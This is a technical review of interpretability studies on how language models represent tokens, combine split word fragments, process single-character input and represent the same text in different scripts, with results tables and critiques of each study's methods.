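To compare the two routes, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and the start of a matching list, for example of translations. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads of one type with their averages over ordinary text. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
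|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Write English words in capitals | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give a synonym or antonym | Little change | Much worse |

Either type of head is enough to copy English words. Random tokens have no joint meaning, so the model can copy them only one by one. The model could also still write words in capitals after either ablation, but this is weak evidence about spelling because the scores count only the first token of each answer.

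Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads had a less clear effect. The two routes were less distinct for single-token words, where token heads may also help with meaning.

With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. These are selected examples, and Feucht and colleagues chose the number of heads to make the effect visible without stopping the copying.

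The concept heads' output does not seem tied to a particular spelling or script. The researchers took the output of these heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest with 80 heads.

### Word arithmetic with the token heads

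Token heads could copy tokens perfectly by identity alone, with no information about spelling. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, looked at what else the heads extract from Llama-2-7B's hidden states. They combined the value weights *V* and output weights *O* of the 80 highest-scoring token heads into a single transformation, the "token lens":

$$L = \sum_{h} O_h V_h$$

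They built a "concept lens" from the concept heads in the same way. They then passed each word through the model after a fixed introductory phrase, took the hidden state at its last token and applied the lens. An analogy counts as correct if the result of

$$L h_{\text{coding}} - L h_{\text{code}} + L h_{\text{dance}}$$

is closer to the vector for "dancing" than to that of any other word in the task.

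They report that the concept lens reached 80% accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, compared with 47% for the raw hidden states. They show the token lens results only as graphs. The token lens did better on participles, such as "coding" and "dancing", than the raw hidden states and the other transformations they compared. Participles were still harder than capital cities, and the wrong answer was often one of the three words in the sum.

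The token heads had no advantage for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, such as "quickly", "bigger" and "greatest", where neither lens did better than adding up the weights of all the model's heads. Keeping only the 256 strongest of a lens's 4,096 directions did not lower its accuracy, so the useful information occupies a limited part of the space.

It is less clear that this information is about spelling. "Coding" and "dancing" share the ending *-ing*, but both are also present participles, and a direction for that grammatical form would give the same result. Verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the token lens, while plural nouns worked with both lenses. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the verb ending has more to do with grammatical agreement than with meaning, which would put grammar in the token subspace as well. The lens only reads hidden states, so the results do not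 show that the model uses this information.

Tasks about single letters would separate spelling from grammar, but the paper is inconsistent about them. Its introduction claims much higher accuracy than raw hidden states at identifying a word's first letter, while its appendix lists capitalising the first letter as an example of a failed task. The arithmetic may explain the failure, because "remember" and "rabbit" can differ from R by the same vector only if the two words have identical vectors. A lens could therefore preserve the initial and still fail this test.

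## Interventions on words split into fragments

When Llama-2-7B copies "windowpane", its concept induction heads attend to the last fragment, "ane", and copy the meaning of the whole word. The model must therefore have already combined the fragments at that position. Researchers call this detokenisation, the reverse of spelling a token out in letters. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which their tokeniser had split into Libert · arian. Such a neuron needs information from both positions, because "arian" also occurs in words such as "vegetarian". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling et al., 2025) traces the term to Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that a model's first layers map word fragments to a representation of meaning.

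### Reading a word from its last fragment

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested how general this is, mostly in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They took words that are normally one token and split them at random into two to five fragments, such as ca · ts for "cats". They then compared the hidden state at the last fragment with the input embeddings of the whole vocabulary, and counted the word as readable if its own embedding was the closest. In a second test, they swapped, deleted or inserted a letter, since a typo also breaks most words into fragments.

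Words that always take several tokens have no embedding to compare with, so the researchers prompted the model to repeat a word twice and inserted the last fragment's hidden state in place of the word. They counted the word as readable if the model wrote it out in full.

| Words | Readable at the best layers | Readable at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| One token, cut artificially | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
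| One token, with a typo | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Always several tokens | 64% (layers 5 to 7) | 77.4% |

The difference in layers may come from the tests. The first test requires a hidden state to closely resemble an embedding, while in the repetition test the model can interpret a state that looks quite different from one.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary. Repetition alone is weak evidence for that, because the last hidden state could contain the fragments in order, and the model could write them out without treating them as a word.

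A comparison with nonwords is more convincing. The researchers made nonwords by shuffling the fragments of 10,000 real words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier could tell words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the layer 13 hidden state at the last fragment. At the second-to-last fragment, it was only 61% accurate, so it seems to respond to complete words, not just to fragments that often occur together. But this control leaves out two-fragment words, which make up 53% of the set.

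### The roles of attention and feed-forward layers

To find out how models combine the fragments, Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in 5,571 two-token words. In the first two or three layers, the second token attended strongly to the first, much more than single-token words attended to the token before them. In later layers, this attention fell by up to 90%, to below the level for single-token words.

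Feed-forward layers seem to act next. In the test with typos, some added a vector that matched the embedding of the correct word, usually a few layers before the hidden state matched it. The researchers then split words such as "eating" into eat · ing and removed only the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, found in about 5% of layers. The share of readable words fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random outputs had almost no effect.

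That test is partly circular, because it removes the vectors that look most like the word and then checks whether the hidden state still looks like the word. A test with capital cities avoids this problem. When the country's name was split in two, Llama-2-7B named the right capital 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers removed random feed-forward outputs and to 41% when they removed the ones that matched the country's name. The model evidently uses the matching outputs to interpret the name.

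### Turning hidden states into new tokens

If a hidden state represents a whole word, it should be possible to turn that state into a new token. Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state from the earliest layer where a word was readable and used linear maps to convert it into an input embedding and an output vector. They trained two small correction matrices on text from the same source and left the rest of the model unchanged. As a baseline, they used the average of the fragments' vectors for each new token and applied the same training.

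The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly. For the new words, the original model only has to predict the first fragment, while the expanded models have to predict the whole word at once.

| Text | New words, original model (%) | New words, averaged vectors (%) | New words, hidden states (%) | All tokens, original model (%) | All tokens, hidden states (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
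| English Wikipedia | 32.2 | 7.1 | 17.1 | 52.2 | 51.9 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 28.0 | 12.3 | 18.0 | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 41.3 | 11.7 | 40.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |

The Arabic result is the best of the three. The expanded model predicted whole words almost as often as the original predicted first fragments. With averaged vectors, overall accuracy on the Arabic text fell to 21.1%, so the hidden states must contain much more than a sum of the fragments. But the three texts are not equally hard. Each new Arabic word occurred at least 50 times in the test data, while the English Wikipedia words needed to occur only once, so the Arabic words were probably more familiar to the model.

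### Attention between fragments in GPT-2's weights

These experiments depend on which words the researchers choose. Kamoda and colleagues avoided that by analysing the first attention layer of GPT-2 Small without running the model. They split each attention score into six terms, one of which depends only on the two tokens and not on their positions (apart from a scale factor):

$$T_{i,j} = \frac{e_i\, W e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

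Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, *W* combines the head's query and key weights, and the σ terms come from normalisation. The researchers can compute this term for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, " sap" has the highest of the 50,257 scores for "iens" and "Al" has the second highest, forming " sapiens" and "Aliens".

To test whether this holds generally, they compared the scores with how often each pair of tokens occurs in web text. They measured the match with AUROC, which is 1 if every pair that occurs scores higher than every pair that doesn't, and 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance. Head 7 averaged 0.88, the highest of the 12 heads. Head 1, which mostly matches a token with itself, averaged 0.40.

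Two other terms depend only on position, and together they favour nearby tokens. Head 7 therefore tends to attend to tokens that are both close and likely partners, even when they are separate words. For " Jackson", its top matches are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Kamoda and colleagues note that a single-token word doesn't need to be combined with the word before it, and that their analysis doesn't explain how the model avoids combining them. The weights also don't show whether later layers use what head 7 copies.

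### Pairs of words that share a fragment

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the process more precisely with activation patching. They split English words that are normally one token, and measured success by comparing the last fragment's hidden state with the one for the intact word. They call the cosine similarity between the two canonicity, and in Llama-2-7B they measure it two layers before the end of the model. The result depends heavily on where the cut falls:

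| Split | Canonicity | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| sh · own | 0.96 | in, on, below |
| show · n | 0.29 | ights, roll, eth |
| med · ian | 0.92 | et, income, of |
| media · n | 0.26 | ation, in, ama |

The model treats the n in show · n as the start of a new word such as "nights", though a person would probably find this split more natural. Across all splits, the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

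The researchers then paired successful splits with failed ones that share a fragment, in two sets of more than 6,000 pairs each. In the first set, the words share their last fragment, as in po · or (0.91) and err · or (0.48), so any difference at the last position must come from attention to the first fragment. In the second set, the words share their first fragment, as in fo · lder (0.94) and fo · od (0.51), so attention brings almost the same information to the last position in both, and the difference comes from the last fragment itself.

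They copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed one and checked whether the hidden state moved towards the successful word. With *c* for the similarity to that word, the share of the gap that a patch closes is

$$\frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

The largest effects were in layer 1, which is the model's second layer because the count starts at zero:

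| Output copied in layer 1 | Same last fragment, gap closed | Same first fragment, gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 53% | 1% |
| Feed-forward | under 28% | 53% |

Copying the attention output from po · or into err · or, for example, makes the model treat the input more like "poor". On average, such patches raised the similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for successful splits. The model's top prediction matched that of the intact word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Patches from unrelated words had almost no effect. The attention patch also had a much weaker effect in ordinary word pairs, such as "the cat" and "a cat", where it closed only 6% of the gap.

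Three of the layer's 32 heads account for most of the attention effect, together closing 39% of the gap. Their output is only slightly aligned with the whole word's embedding (average cosine similarity 0.05). Busigin and Pinter infer that attention supplies a small signal about the first fragment, which the feed-forward layer combines with the last fragment to form the word.

The evidence for the attention stage is stronger than the evidence for the feed-forward stage. When the patch goes from fo · lder to fo · od, the copied feed-forward output would contain information about "lder" even if that layer did no combining, and later layers could then combine the fragments. Removing the layer's feed-forward output lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, but removing layer 0's feed-forward output lowered it by a similar amount.

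Busigin and Pinter also disagree with the idea that the feed-forward layers look words up in a store, but their experiment doesn't settle the question. When they scaled the layer 1 output from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly, whereas they would expect a lookup to produce a sudden jump. However, they scaled the output after the layer had computed it, so the effect would probably be gradual even if the layer had looked up a word.

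### Longer words and twelve models

Words with more fragments take more layers. In Llama-2-7B, the hidden state after layer 2 was enough to close 80% of the gap for words with two fragments, while words with six fragments took until layer 6. Most of the increase came with the third fragment, and each additional fragment added less than one layer.

The middle fragments pass information along. Some words, such as ant · ic · ipa · tion and part · ic · ipa · tion, differ only in their first fragment. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the hidden states at the middle fragments of a successful split with those from a failed one, canonicity at the last fragment fell by up to 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words. The middle fragments are the same in both words, so the drop must come from information they had received from the first fragment. The drop is fairly small, which suggests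 that the last fragment gets much of its information directly from the first.

The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, but the number of layers varied widely. The table shows the first layer at which patching the hidden state closed at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | 2 fragments | 3 fragments | 4 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
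| Llama-2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B | Rotary | 16 to 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

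The models differ in how they represent position. Rotary encoding rotates query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so the match between them depends on the distance between the two tokens. ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Models with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-2, must compute distances from their position vectors. Busigin and Pinter summarise the range as one to five layers for rotary models and five to ten for models with learned positions. They suggest that a head in a rotary model can find the previous fragment in one step.

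GPT-J and GPT-Neo are the closest comparison because they share a tokeniser and training text. GPT-J needed one layer and GPT-Neo needed five. GPT-J is also larger, but size is unlikely to be the reason, since OPT 6.7B is larger still and needed ten layers. Confirming that position encodings explain the difference would require training models that are identical in every other respect.

In GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the hidden state after the second layer closed only 2.3% of the gap, which also limits what the weights of GPT-2's first layer can explain. Kamoda and colleagues thought they might have captured the main mechanism in that layer, but it probably only begins the process in GPT-2 Small, although that model was not among the twelve.

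### Detecting failure early

If the early layers do most of the work, their hidden states should show whether a split will succeed. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and averaged the hidden states of each group after layer 2. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}} \rVert}$$

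The further a hidden state lies along *d*, the more likely success is. In Llama-2-7B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on words in Wikipedia sentences. A probe trained on isolated words scored 0.91 on new words in sentences. Across the twelve models, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

These figures leave out the middle 60% of splits, which are the hardest to classify. The probe may also work partly by recognising fragments that usually fail. No word had splits in both the training and test data, but a last fragment such as "n" could occur in both. The splits in the sentences were artificial too, so it is unknown how well the probe would work on rare words and names that the tokeniser always splits.

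### Words entered one character at a time

The most extreme split gives every character its own token. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) entered multiple-choice questions in this form and checked whether the original tokens reappeared inside the model. At each layer, they compared every character's hidden state with the input embeddings and listed the five best matches. The recovery score is the share of the question's original tokens that appear anywhere in these lists. A token so counts even if it appears in the wrong place, but a stricter version that looked only at the token's own characters led to the same main conclusions.

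The table gives results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The recovery score is the highest from any layer.

| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens (%) | Accuracy, single characters (%) | Recovery score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8 | 93.3 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6 | 93.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 | 52.8 | 69.9 |

Gemma and Qwen lost very little accuracy, even though they were trained on ordinary tokens. Smaller models in the same families lost much more, with Gemma 2 2B dropping 33.7 points and Qwen2.5 1.5B dropping 24.5. Mistral 7B fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, about chance for four options.

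The highest recovery score predicts accuracy poorly, since Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama but was far more accurate. Qwen recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters. Yang and colleagues find that accuracy is more closely linked to recovery in early layers, though only between models of the same family. Gemma recovered most tokens in its early layers, while Llama recovered about a quarter in its early layers and most of the rest in its middle and late layers.

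To test whether the models use the recovered words, the researchers removed the direction of each original token's output vector from the hidden states at its characters. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in the early layers but hardly at all when it began late. The quarter of tokens that Llama recovered early therefore seem to matter most in that model. However, every removal continued to the last layer, so starting earlier also meant changing more layers. Qwen2.5 7B has separate input and output vectors, so in that model the researchers measured recovery with the input vectors but removed the directions of the output vectors.

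They also blocked attention between characters of the same original token. Blocking it from an early layer onward lowered accuracy substantially, while blocking it only in later layers had much less effect. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered recovery scores in all three models. As the formula is written, the block also stops a character from attending to itself, which may add to these drops. Even so, the results are consistent with the patching experiments, which also indicate that early attention between the parts of a word is important.

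### Differences between model families

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's representation of a word is close to the sum of its parts. They used 3,432 English words that six models can represent as either one token or two. For "limit", they fed "li" and "mit" to a model separately, added the two hidden states and, after applying a rotation fitted on other words, compared the sum with the hidden state for the whole word. A word counted as correct if its own hidden state was the closest match to the sum.

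The models fell into three groups:

| Models | Match between sum and whole word |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Aya Expanse 8B | High throughout the model |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Falcon 7B | Good in early layers, lower towards the end |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | Moderate for embeddings, then almost none |

The base versions of the models, before instruction tuning, showed the same pattern. Words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", matched better than words without them, such as "limit". When Peng and colleagues gave the models both fragments together, the Llama models also matched well in their middle layers. The researchers infer that Llama models need to process the fragments together, whereas in Gemma a simple sum is enough. But when the fragments are in the same text, the hidden state at the second fragment may already represent the whole word, so a good match doesn't show that the model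 adds the parts.

The models fell into the same three groups when the researchers trained a probe to predict word length. In most models, accuracy was highest in the early layers, dropped in the middle and rose again at the end. In the Llama models, it dropped to a low level very quickly, while in Gemma and Aya it stayed fairly high. A probe trained to predict whether a word has meaningful parts worked well in every layer of every model.

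Peng and colleagues suspect that the training data cause these differences, but developers have not published enough about the data for anyone to check. Position encoding does not seem to explain them. Gemma 2 2B and Llama-2-7B both use rotary encoding, and each needed two layers to combine two fragments. Models can evidently combine fragments at a similar depth and still represent the result differently.

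### Other scripts and words without spaces

All the patching, ablation and blocking experiments used English. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence from other languages. It applied the repetition test to fourteen languages, mostly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found that models often combine fragments in steps. For example, when the name "Layla" was split into L · ay · la, the model could repeat "Lay" from the hidden state at "ay" after the first layer, and the whole name from the hidden state at "la" after the fifth. This stepwise combining occurred in languages as different as English and Gujarati.

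They then used these hidden states to create embeddings for new tokens, as in the Arabic test, and trained those embeddings further. For several languages in non-Latin scripts, this worked about 20 points better than standard ways of initialising embeddings. The hidden states at the ends of words therefore contain useful information in those scripts too. The experiments do not show which heads or layers combine the fragments, or whether the model depends on the result in the way the English experiments suggest.

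Some scripts are also split much more finely than the words in those experiments. Qwen3 needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia, an Indian language with its own script, as for the same content in English, although the texts have similar numbers of characters. If an English token averages three to five characters, Odia must take two or three tokens per character. The model then has to combine tokens into characters as well as words, and a six-character word could have 12 to 18 fragments. Busigin and Pinter tested words with at most six fragments, all made of complete letters.

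Writing systems also differ in how they use spaces. In English, a token that begins with a space usually marks the start of a word, so the model only has to detect where the word ends. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't mark the start of words this way, and none of them was among the fourteen languages tested. Two of the languages tested were Burmese, which puts spaces between phrases, and Vietnamese, which puts them between syllables. Because Mehta and colleagues took their candidate words from the tokeniser's division of the text, a "word" in those two languages may be a phrase or a syllable.

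GPT-2's head 7 links " Peter" and " Jackson" as well as " sap" and "iens", so early attention can bring related tokens together across a space. The effect is much weaker for "the cat", which shows that models do not treat all neighbouring tokens alike. Models could plausibly combine Chinese characters into words in a similar way. The English results probably extend to languages such as Russian and Arabic when tokens contain whole letters and spaces separate words. For Chinese, or for Odia split into bytes, they are only a reasonable starting hypothesis.

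## Comparing the same text in different scripts

The experiments on word fragments changed how the tokeniser cuts a word, but not its letters. Changing the script is a more drastic test because it replaces the letters too. The Serbian word *grad* ("city") can also be written град, which shares no letters or letter tokens with the Latin spelling. A neuron or latent that is active on both spellings cannot be responding to particular tokens. One that is active on only one spelling may represent the token, the script or something else that changed with them.

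Kaushal and Mahowald's probes on multilingual BART found letter information in four scripts, but the words differed between scripts. A paired comparison keeps the sentence and language the same and changes only the script, to see which internal features change.

One way to make pairs of the same text in different scripts is romanisation, for example converting Hindi from Devanagari to Latin letters. Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters, but they spell some words differently from a character-by-character converter, which turns समय ("time") into *samaya* where people usually type *samay*. Automatic romanisation therefore makes the text less familiar as well as changing its script.

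The other way is to use a language with two established scripts. Serbian readers use both Cyrillic and Latin, and a simple mapping from Cyrillic letters to Latin ones produces text that a Serbian could have written. But the two scripts may not be equally common in training data. *One Language, Two Scripts* describes their everyday use as nearly equal, but a 2016 estimate from Serbia's internet domain registry puts the ratio at roughly 70:30 in favour of Latin.

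To compare the set of features *A* for one version with the set *B* for the other, researchers use the Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number in either set:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Scores in between are lower than the percentage of members shared. For example, two sets of equal size that share 40% of their members score 0.25, and two that share two thirds score 0.5.

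### Selecting neurons for a language

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) asked whether neurons that seem specific to one language respond to the language itself or to its script. They tested Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 on parallel sentences in eleven languages, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Japanese.

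To find such neurons, they used an existing measure called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron, they computed $P_k$, the share of tokens in language *k* on which its activation is positive. They then scaled these shares to add up to 1 and computed their entropy, which Heap and colleagues had used to measure how a latent's activation spreads across tokens:

$$p_k = \frac{P_k}{\sum_j P_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

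Low entropy means the neuron is active mainly in one or a few languages. Verma and colleagues discarded neurons that were not active often enough in any language, then kept the 1% with the lowest entropy. They assigned each remaining neuron to every language in which its activity passed a fixed threshold, so one neuron can belong to two or three languages.

The same measure was applied to SAE latents, with the extra condition that a latent be active in 98% of the examples and on 10% of the tokens in at least one language. A latent for a topic such as disease could hardly meet that condition, so the method can only find latents for something present in nearly every sentence of a language.

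### Native and romanised text

Verma and colleagues ran the whole selection on the original texts, then on romanised versions with diacritics (as in *hindī*), and again with the diacritics removed. The overlap between a language's native and romanised sets averaged about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. Shuffling the words of each sentence instead gave an overlap of about 0.60. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap for neurons peaked at roughly 0.3 around layer 9 of 16, while the overlap for latents stayed low in every layer.

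The paper concludes that even larger models process different scripts through separate sets of features. But the overlap more than doubled between the two Llama models, and an overlap score of 0.25 means that about 40% of each set's neurons are shared if the sets are similar in size.

The selection method also exaggerates the separation, because a neuron's entropy depends on all the languages in the run. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Hindi tokens in either script. If it is active on 5% of the tokens in each of three other languages, its entropy is 0.72. When those languages are romanised too, the neuron may be active on more of their tokens, because they share letters with romanised Hindi. If the figure rises to 30% for each language, the entropy becomes 1.33, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four languages. The neuron then drops out of the romanised Hindi set, although its response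 to Hindi has not changed.

The English results show that this happens. English is already in Latin letters, so its text is the same in both runs. Yet Verma and colleagues report English neurons that qualified only in the native run, which must be because the other languages' scripts changed.

Romanised text had almost no neurons in common with English, which Verma and colleagues take as a sign that romanised languages do not become more like English inside the model. However, the small overlap is unsurprising given the same method, which selects only neurons that are active in few languages and so would have excluded any that responded to Latin letters in general.

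Removing the diacritics from romanised text changes its tokens but not its script or language. The sets of neurons for the two romanised versions overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the set for the native text. They should have been nearly the same if the neurons responded to script alone, so at least some of the neurons that look specific to a script probably respond to particular tokens.

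The models' unfamiliarity with romanised text may also matter. To test this, Verma and colleagues had the models translate both versions into English. The scores below are BERTScores, which measure how similar a translation is to a reference translation.

| Language | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanised | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
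| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Lack of understanding could explain much of the low overlap for Japanese, but it can explain little of it for Russian. Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so romanising Chinese makes the text ambiguous and does not keep its meaning exactly the same.

### Replacing and removing the neurons

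To find out what the selected neurons do, Verma and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations on Hindi text with their average activations on English text, and vice versa. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. A ratio of 1 in the table means that the replacement did not change perplexity.

| Model | Text | Neurons found only in the native run | Neurons found in both runs |
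|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | English | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | Hindi | 7.74 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B | English | 5.21 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Hindi | 0.68 | 2.23 |

In the Llama models, replacing neurons found only in the native-script run had a larger effect than replacing those also found in the romanised run. Replacing random neurons gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.00. The Gemma results are harder to interpret because replacing neurons found in both runs also had an effect, at least in Hindi.

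Replacing Hindi neurons had opposite effects on the two Llama models, making the text much more predictable for the smaller one and much less predictable for the larger one. Verma and colleagues explain that the smaller model switched to English, which it finds easier to predict, while the larger one sometimes switched to languages such as Bengali. This explanation only works if they measured perplexity on the models' own continuations, because switching to English would not make a fixed Hindi sentence more predictable.

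The paper's summaries of these experiments contradict each other. According to the main text, neurons unaffected by a change of script are necessary for generating text, but according to the appendix, features not tied to script are unimportant for it. The Llama results fit the appendix better.

Another experiment set to zero the neurons that had qualified on both ordinary and shuffled text. This made the models mix scripts inside words. Llama 3.2 1B turned किरायेदारों (*kirayedaron*, "tenants") into किरायedarों, and Gemma 2 2B turned 斯坦福 ("Stanford") into 斯坦ford. Verma and colleagues did not see this when they removed random neurons. In both examples, the Latin letters continue the word from roughly where the other script stopped. The models evidently still represented how the rest of the word sounds or is spelled, even though they no longer kept to one script.

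### Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin

*One Language, Two Scripts* instead examines all the latents active at the last token of a sentence, whether or not they favour one language. It covers three or four layers in each of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dataset has only 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence.

Averaged over models and layers, the latents for the same sentence in the two scripts had an overlap of 0.58. The overlap was 0.28 for unrelated sentences in the two scripts and 0.19 for unrelated Serbian and English sentences. A sentence and its paraphrase in the same script had an overlap of about 0.54, so paraphrasing changed the latents at least as much as switching scripts did.

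The difference in score between the same sentence in both scripts and unrelated sentences grew with model size. In the smallest model, the same sentence scored 0.50, barely above the 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the largest, the scores were 0.65 and 0.21.

Karne's follow-up paper, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), used 300 sentences and averaged the scores over every layer of Gemma 3 27B. An AI model wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them.

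| Difference between the texts | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

Comparing Serbian with Russian cannot isolate language completely, because a translation also uses different words. Still, changing the script clearly had the smallest effect. The overlap between scripts remained high through most of the model and fell sharply near the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, with a different type of SAE, the overlap averaged only 0.48, but changing the script again had the smallest effect.

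Serbian text in Cyrillic needs about 15% more tokens than the same text in Latin letters. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between sentences.

Measuring at the last token probably raises the scores for script. Sentences in this dataset normally end in a full stop, which is the same token in both scripts, and the hidden state there can summarise the sentence without containing much information about its letters. The shared full stop cannot explain why matching sentences score higher than unrelated ones, since those end in full stops too. When Karne averaged over all tokens instead, the order of the comparisons stayed the same, but the scores were no longer clearly different from the baselines.

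Because these measurements come from the end of a sentence, they also do not show what happens to letter features, such as whether a latent that responds to tokens beginning with *s* would respond to the Cyrillic с, which has the same sound.

### Do the studies conflict?

Verma and colleagues find little overlap between scripts and the Serbian studies find a lot, but both results can be true even in the same layer of the same model. In the middle of Gemma 3 27B, about 22 latents are active at the end of a sentence. Suppose that, for each script, 19 of these are shared with the other script and three are not. The overlap is then 19 out of 25, or 0.76. A search for latents that are active mainly in one language's text could leave out the 19 shared latents and select only the script-specific ones, which do not overlap.

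The selection rules make such a difference likely. Verma and colleagues would discard a latent for a meaning that occurs in many languages because it has high entropy, whereas Karne counts it every time it is active.

The studies also use different texts and models. Karne argues that romanised text is largely artificial, so comparisons that use it mix the effect of script with that of unfamiliarity. Most of the models in the romanisation study are much smaller than Gemma 3 27B, and script also mattered more in the smaller Gemma 3 models. Running the LAPE selection on Serbian in both scripts would show how much of the gap comes from the texts and how much from the choice of features.

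Two results fit the idea that models share more between scripts in the middle layers than near the output. In the Serbian experiments, the overlap between scripts drops near the output, where the model has to choose tokens in one script. The neurons that Verma and colleagues studied overlap most in the middle layers. The romanisation study, however, finds much less sharing overall.

### Feature labels in two scripts

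Researchers often rely on automatic labels, like those Heap and colleagues tested, to tell what a latent represents. If a latent is labeled "diseases and conditions", a user will probably expect it to respond to a sentence about disease in any language the model handles well.

To test such labels, Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a topic or meaning. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents. A miss means that the latent was not active on another version of the same sentence.

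| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase (% missed) | Original Russian translation | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

English and Russian have an advantage because Karne used them to select the latents. Comparing the two Serbian scripts is fairer because Karne used neither for the selection. The latents miss both scripts equally often at layer 16, but by layer 53 they miss Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. The ratio was almost the same with labels from a second language model.

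One latent labeled "mice" was active on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about diabetic mice, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Anyone using such a latent to monitor a model would miss some content in Cyrillic and could not tell this from the label.

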